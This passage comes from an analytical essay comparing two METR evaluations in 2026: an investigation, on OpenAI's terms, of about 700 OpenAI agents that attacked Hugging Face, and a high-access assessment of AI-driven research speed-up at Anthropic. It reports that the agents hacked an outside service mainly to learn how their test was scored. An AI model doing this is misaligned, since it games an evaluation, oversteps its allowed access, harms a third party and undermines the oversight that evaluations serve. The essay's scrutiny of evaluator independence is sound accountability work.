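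The agents' motives are even harder to judge. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and much less to steal answers. The agents' written reasoning is good evidence for this, but the team saw most of it through Sol's sympathetic summaries. METR called its conclusions "preliminary", and that caution is especially warranted for this one.

#### If the result had been worse

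OpenAI let METR publish a result that was already embarrassing, which is some evidence of good faith. But OpenAI could not have hidden the attack, because Hugging Face had its own records and had published a timeline. A damaging fact that existed only in OpenAI's data would have been a harder test of good faith. OpenAI would have had the right to remove it, and METR's only firm right was to describe the terms it had worked under.

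### Whether to call it independent

It is easy to argue that the investigation was not independent. OpenAI selected the investigators, set the dates, agreed to the list of questions, supplied the data and the tool for reading it, and could cut the text. If an airline had arranged an inquiry into its own crash this way, few people would call it independent. The investigators also admitted that they were influenced by their hope that developers would invite outsiders again. Mother Jones called the result "not exactly a complete study". The legal scholars who wanted a federal body with the power to compel evidence had much the same complaint.

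Still, without METR's report, readers would have had only OpenAI's account. People had thought that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and METR's report put the number at about 700. OpenAI published its own report the same day, so METR wasn't the only source of new facts. But METR also told readers what its data left out, which questions it had not been free to answer and where its methods might have failed. A company investigating itself has little reason to volunteer any of that, and OpenAI might never have compiled the fuller set of transcripts if outsiders hadn't complained about the first set.

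The two reports don't independently confirm each other, because they use data from the same company and OpenAI acknowledges that METR and Redwood's work informed its own analysis. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

The reply shows that the investigation was worth doing, but doesn't make it independent. METR reached its own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled most of the conditions it worked under, so "outside investigation on OpenAI's terms" would be a fairer description. Readers can rely on the investigation for what the agents did in one week of July, but it offers little help with why the agents did it, how badly OpenAI's safeguards had failed, or whether it could happen again.

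### The October assessment at Anthropic

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR on 15 October, but the study was not done under those terms. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, that the work began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them. METR calls the study a "high-access" assessment.

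Anthropic invited METR and didn't pay it, though METR receives free tokens from the companies it works with, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a large financial interest in how outsiders saw its progress.

METR saw far more of Anthropic than its investigators had seen of OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of how efficient the company's methods had become, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. The scope of the interviews was wide and known to both sides beforehand, but it excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information as too sensitive.

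Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than they did about measuring the speed-up. The researchers' help must have saved weeks, but it also let the people closest to Anthropic's own estimate help shape METR's.

METR asked whether progress had sped up, how much of the speedup was due to AI, and whether anything would soon slow progress down. It presented its conclusions as answers to broad questions it had published separately in October. OpenAI's list, by contrast, had left out some of the questions METR most wanted to ask.

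Anthropic had as much power over the text as OpenAI, since it could redact any non-public information, and it used that power much more heavily. METR submitted a private report of about 100 pages, and the public version replaced even the detailed description of the data METR had seen with a summary. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on missing material.

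#### A twofold speed-up

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a benchmark index developed by Epoch AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they used to in two.

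METR's overall judgement of a twofold speed-up has a wider range, from 1.3 to 3, because it has to allow for doubts about what the scores mean as well as the statistical uncertainty covered by the narrower interval. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. METR also listed reasons why its figure might be too low, including signs that some growth rates had risen again recently.

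The staff surveys add little. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. If those answers were a good guide to the company's progress, the speed-up would be far more than twofold. METR called the surveys hard to interpret, which is consistent with its own trial with programmers.

METR's claim about the future needs the most careful reading. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, which some news coverage shortened to "No bottlenecks". But METR had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and it told readers it wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers can't judge which of METR's successive views was best.

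He also reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the main finding more believable because they weren't simply confirming what they already thought. The team still had some disagreement. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment, read the report and thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, while METR's companion review called it only plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

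#### What would have counted as bad news

Publication of the twofold figure is weak evidence that Anthropic would have accepted an unwelcome one, because it isn't clear which result the company would have disliked. Faster progress alarms people who worry about AI, but it appeals to investors. It also fitted Anthropic's public position, since Dario Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up its own development.

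The companion review is a better test because in it METR disagreed with the company about the company's own threshold. Another better test is the critical review METR (2026) published in May, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

### What the better terms changed

At Anthropic, access changed both METR's answer and its confidence in that answer. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models' scores made that much harder to believe. METR also had the records to rule out another explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. At OpenAI, the team couldn't test explanations in a comparable way because it couldn't run the main model or study its training.

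METR's other autumn review at Anthropic covered a different section of the same August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The other team, which had wider access, could compare what Anthropic had written with the data behind it. A reader who knew only that METR had reviewed the risk report would miss this difference, so it is worth looking up the terms of each review, even when the evaluator and the developer are the same.

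METR had better access for the October report, but its work was no easier to check. The Hugging Face report includes dozens of excerpts from the agents' reasoning, with counts, charts and a description of how METR produced them. An outside researcher could use these to argue that METR had misread the agents' motives. The October report omits the most important evidence, and METR conceded that it didn't meet the standard of public evidence Cotra had called for in September.

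The October assessment therefore supports a broader conclusion, but readers have to take more of it on trust. Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably sped up considerably, since the index, the surveys and the company's statements all support this, though all of them come from Anthropic. METR's conclusions about exactly how much progress sped up, AI's share of the speedup and the absence of bottlenecks depend much more on its own judgement. Anthropic's newer terms, which limit redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, could reduce how much readers must take on trust if the company applies them as written.

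| Question | Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Research speed-up at Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and who paid? | OpenAI agreed to METR; no fee, about $400,000 of free computing | Anthropic invited METR; no fee, free tokens |
| What could it see? | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine researchers; couldn't run the main model | Unreleased models' scores, compute records, surveys, about 15 interviews; some sensitive topics excluded |
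| Who set the questions? | Seven agreed with OpenAI, which added one; causes and safeguards excluded | METR answered broad questions it had published itself, within an agreed scope |
| How long did it have? | Two days, extended to six | 11 weeks |
| Who could change the text? | OpenAI could redact anything non-public; METR reports no important cuts beyond those it noted | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and cut most of the best evidence |
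| Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Strongly on scale, less on tampering, least on motive | Fairly well on a speed-up; its causes and future rest on METR's judgement |
| What if the result had been bad? | It was, and OpenAI let METR publish, but Hugging Face had its own records | Unclear for the main finding; METR did publish a disagreement about the early-warning threshold |
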